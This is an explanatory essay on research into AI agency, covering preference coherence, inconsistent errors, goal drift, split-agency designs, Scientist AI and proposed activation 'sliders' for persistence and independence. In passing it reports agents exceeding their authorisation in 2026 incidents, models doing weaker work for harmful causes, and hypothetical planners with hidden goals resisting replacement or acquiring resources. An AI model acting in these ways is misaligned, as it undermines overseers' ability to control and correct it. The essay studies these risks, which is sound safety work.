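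In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues asked the models to compare countries, and found that the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context. Its rankings differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while those of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, differed in 15. So larger models' preferences may be more consistent within one context but less consistent across several. A fixed set of goals should produce both kinds of consistency.

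In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first replicated the earlier result, finding that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices across seven models. Then they told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know what was at stake compared the work.

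If the models' preferences acted as incentives, the judges should have favoured work done for outcomes the model ranked highly. They did so in 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect it. An assistant that does its best for every user might also show no difference, even if it had preferences. But the models' work got worse when the prize would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause, which complicates this reading.

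In people, a strong preference usually affects what they choose, how hard they work and what they do in other settings. In language models, these effects don't always occur together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a related question by comparing preferences from economic choice tasks with those inferred from play in strategic games. Its model of behaviour allows for occasional random choices, so a mistake doesn't have to count as a change of preference.

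### Inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Mazeika and colleagues. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split a system's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers vary around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

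Suppose two coding agents attempt a task with two tests. The first always passes one test and always fails the other. The second passes each test in half of its runs. Both have an average error of 0.5. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second agent's error is half bias and half variance (0.25 each), so its incoherence is 50%.

Hägele and colleagues gave exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the rise, because long attempts at a question were more inconsistent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate.

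As the Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions stayed as inconsistent or became more so. Incoherence is easy to misread because it measures only the share of a system's error that is due to variance. An agent that fails every test in a random tenth of its runs has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. Its incoherence is therefore 90%, although it is the most reliable of the three agents in this example. A low error rate can raise a better model's incoherence, but it cannot explain why incoherence was higher on long questions, since the models got more of those wrong.

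The table compares the two studies.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Hägele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do a model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes? | When a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? |
| Systems | 23 language models | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family |
| Material | Choices between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes | Exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each |
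| Main result | Cycles in under 1% of triples in the largest models | More inconsistent errors as reasoning and actions get longer |
| Effect of size | More consistent preferences | More consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest |
| How the study counts answers that vary | As noise around an average preference | As inconsistency |

The last row shows why the two results don't conflict. If a model picks A over B in 80 of 100 attempts, Mazeika and colleagues can fit a clear preference for A, while Hägele and colleagues would count the variation as inconsistency. Similarly, a chess player may have firm, orderly political opinions and still blunder in a different way every game. Mazeika and colleagues measure preference coherence, while Hägele and colleagues measure something closer to Ngo's internal unity, because their results show whether a system's actions consistently combine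 to produce one result, though this measurement also depends on skill.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. In effect, the models improved faster at identifying the right goal than at pursuing it consistently. This is some evidence that having a goal and pursuing it steadily are separate abilities, even in a system trained only for this task.

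They concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion depends on which goal training rewards. In their tasks, the training objective was much the same as the intended one. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would get better at pursuing the wrong objective. Developers can also reduce some inconsistency by averaging several attempts. Averaging four cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt, so averaging won't always be possible, but developers have strong reasons to look for other corrections, and these would also make a system with a wrong goal more effective.

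### Keeping a goal during a long task

Ngo thought internal unity required a system to keep the same goal for more than a few minutes. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by giving them a goal in their initial instructions and then exposing them to pressure from competing objectives. All the agents drifted to some extent, but the best one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Tokens are the word fragments a language model processes, and 100,000 of them are about the length of a novel.

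Drift differs from the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured. If an agent drifts towards the same competing objective in every run, its errors are consistent and count as bias. A long task can therefore weaken an agent's pursuit of its goal through either drift or inconsistency, and reducing one may not reduce the other.

Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted more as they became more prone to copy patterns in the growing record of their task. For example, a purchasing agent that has ordered from the same supplier forty times may do so again because the record is full of such orders, even though its instructions now favour another supplier. Dickinson's test for rats would help an observer tell whether the agent has adopted a new goal. If the agent keeps placing the orders after they stop achieving anything, it is acting from something like habit.

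Such tests are hard to run after the fact. When AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do in several incidents in 2026, investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents did and wrote, but could only infer what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Removing one trait and keeping the rest

The evidence that the traits diverge from model to model is encouraging for Ngo's plan to train away the dangerous ones. But models differ in many ways at once, so an engineer testing the plan needs to change one trait in a single system and see what happens to the others.

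Effort is easy to change with a prompt. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The first instruction somewhat improved the towers it built, and the second made them worse. But effort is a poor trait to remove for safety, because nobody would buy a system that didn't try.

Blind pursuit looks like a better candidate for separation. *Just Do It!?* found that models trained specifically to use computers were less prone to it than general-purpose models, which suggests that developers can reduce the trait without giving up skill at using computers. But even the best model pursued unsuitable tasks in more than 60% of cases. The comparison was also between different models, so something other than the specialised training may explain the gap.

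### Dividing agency among several systems

Some AI safety writers have proposed keeping the traits but placing them in different systems. They divide an agent into its goals, its knowledge of the situation, its ability to plan and its ability to act. Each could come from a separate source, with software or people passing information between them.

People already divide agency in this way. A business coach suggests plans to a client, who supplies the goal and carries out whichever plan she likes. A doctor may diagnose an illness and plan the treatment, while the patient gives himself the injections. The executor of a will supplies the knowledge, plans and actions, but takes the goals from the person who died.

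A charity might use one AI system to map where malaria is spreading and another to draft plans for reducing it. Its staff would choose a plan, and a third system would order the mosquito nets. The planner would have no stake in the result, so it would have no reason of its own to resist replacement. If a plan included buying the planner more computing power, the staff could reject it.

One main doubt is whether a developer can train a powerful planner that has no goals of its own. People can work out how a burglar might enter their house without wanting to rob it, so planning for someone else's goal is clearly possible. But training might still produce a planner with its own goals, which could distort its plans in ways the developer's staff wouldn't notice. A reluctance to suggest certain plans, such as illegal ones, would be much less worrying.

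The parts also might not stay separate in use. Good plans often include finding out more, so planning, knowledge and action have to work closely together. If the charity's staff approve every plan without reading it, the whole arrangement acts like one agent, although no part of it is one. The examples from human life show that the division can be useful, but they don't show that an AI planner would lack goals, because every part of a human organisation is a person who already has all the traits. The proposal describes possible designs, which its supporters do not claim to have tested.

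### An AI that explains but does not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical design called "Scientist AI". Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, describe it as a non-agentic system that would explain the world from observations and never act to please people or fulfil ideals. It could help with scientific research and protect against misaligned agents, which Bengio and colleagues expected others to keep building.

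Richens and colleagues prove that a generally competent agent must contain a model of the world, but their theorem doesn't rule out such a model in a system that isn't an agent. In people, too, understanding and ambition vary somewhat independently.

But research involves action. In the block tasks, the models fell short mainly in gathering information, and they had to decide when to measure again. A system that only explains the observations it receives would have to leave such decisions to someone else. It could identify the most informative measurement and let a person decide whether to make it, which would be safe but slow. A user who wanted faster results could connect the system's answers directly to laboratory equipment, but the combined system would then be an agent, even though the explaining system alone is not.

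### Sliders for agency

Boddy and Joseph want to keep agents but control how agentic they are. They choose three dimensions that they consider independent of intelligence:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a person for guidance.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, by changing its methods when they fail.

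They propose to measure and adjust each dimension inside the model. Engineers would collect examples of a model working through tasks with more or less persistence, say, and train a probe to find the direction in its internal activity that goes with the difference. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up this activity at one layer of the network, and *v* is the direction for persistence, the system would replace *h* by

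h′ = h + αv.

A positive α should make the model more persistent and a negative one less so. A second probe would measure persistence, and a controller would adjust α until the measurement matched the level someone set on a slider. An agent that helps run a power station might have high persistence, for reliability, but low rigidity and independence. A research assistant might have more independence.

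The method extends earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change a chatbot's representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs empirical validation. Probing for persistence is very different from probing for a user's age, which a model can represent at a given moment, because persistence is a pattern in what the model does over many steps. A probe might detect talk about persistence and miss the behaviour.

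The sliders would work independently only if the directions were at right angles. Suppose the directions for persistence and independence each have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Moving the model's activity one unit towards persistence then also moves it 0.6 units towards independence. Engineers could correct for this unless the two directions were the same.

The proposal would therefore be a useful experiment even if it failed as a safety measure. If agency is a single property, turning down persistence should also reduce independence and rigidity, in behaviour as well as in the probe's readings, whereas if agency is a loose cluster, the other two should stay about the same. The result would be stronger evidence than any comparison between models, because the experimenter would have changed one thing in one system. Rough tests of the outcome already exist, since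 Arike and colleagues' task measures persistence under pressure, and Trhlik and colleagues measure something close to rigidity by changing the context.

### Whether competition would put the traits back

Even if engineers can remove a trait, companies may not want them to. A firm can charge more for an agent that finishes a week's work unsupervised than for one that keeps asking for approval. Everitt and colleagues say there are plenty of incentives to make models more goal-directed, and that a good measure of the trait could help developers train for it. A test designed for safety can therefore be used to make more marketable agents. This objection is stronger against Scientist AI as a replacement for agents than as a guard against them, because a guard doesn't require other companies to stop building agents.

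Boddy and Joseph suggest that governments could require tests before release, set stricter limits on agency for riskier uses, and forbid systems above a certain level of agency. They also suggest insurance that costs more for more agentic systems. If an unsupervised agent earned a firm $10,000 a year more than a supervised one but cost $15,000 more to insure, the firm would choose the supervised one. Both approaches require a reliable way to measure agency, which nobody yet has. Premiums also can't reflect the full cost of a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer.

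Competition also doesn't reward every trait equally. Customers pay for planning, persistence and independence because these get work done. They have little reason to pay for a system that resists correction, keeps its preferences when they ask for something else, or carries on with a task that no longer makes sense. If those traits can be separated from the useful ones, commercial pressure might help remove them, as it does with other defects. The exception is a race in which the buyer cares more about speed than control. A government that believed it was losing such a race might ask a single system to improve itself as fast as possible. The system's long planning horizon, broad knowledge of its own situation and tendency to acquire resources would then all look like advantages.
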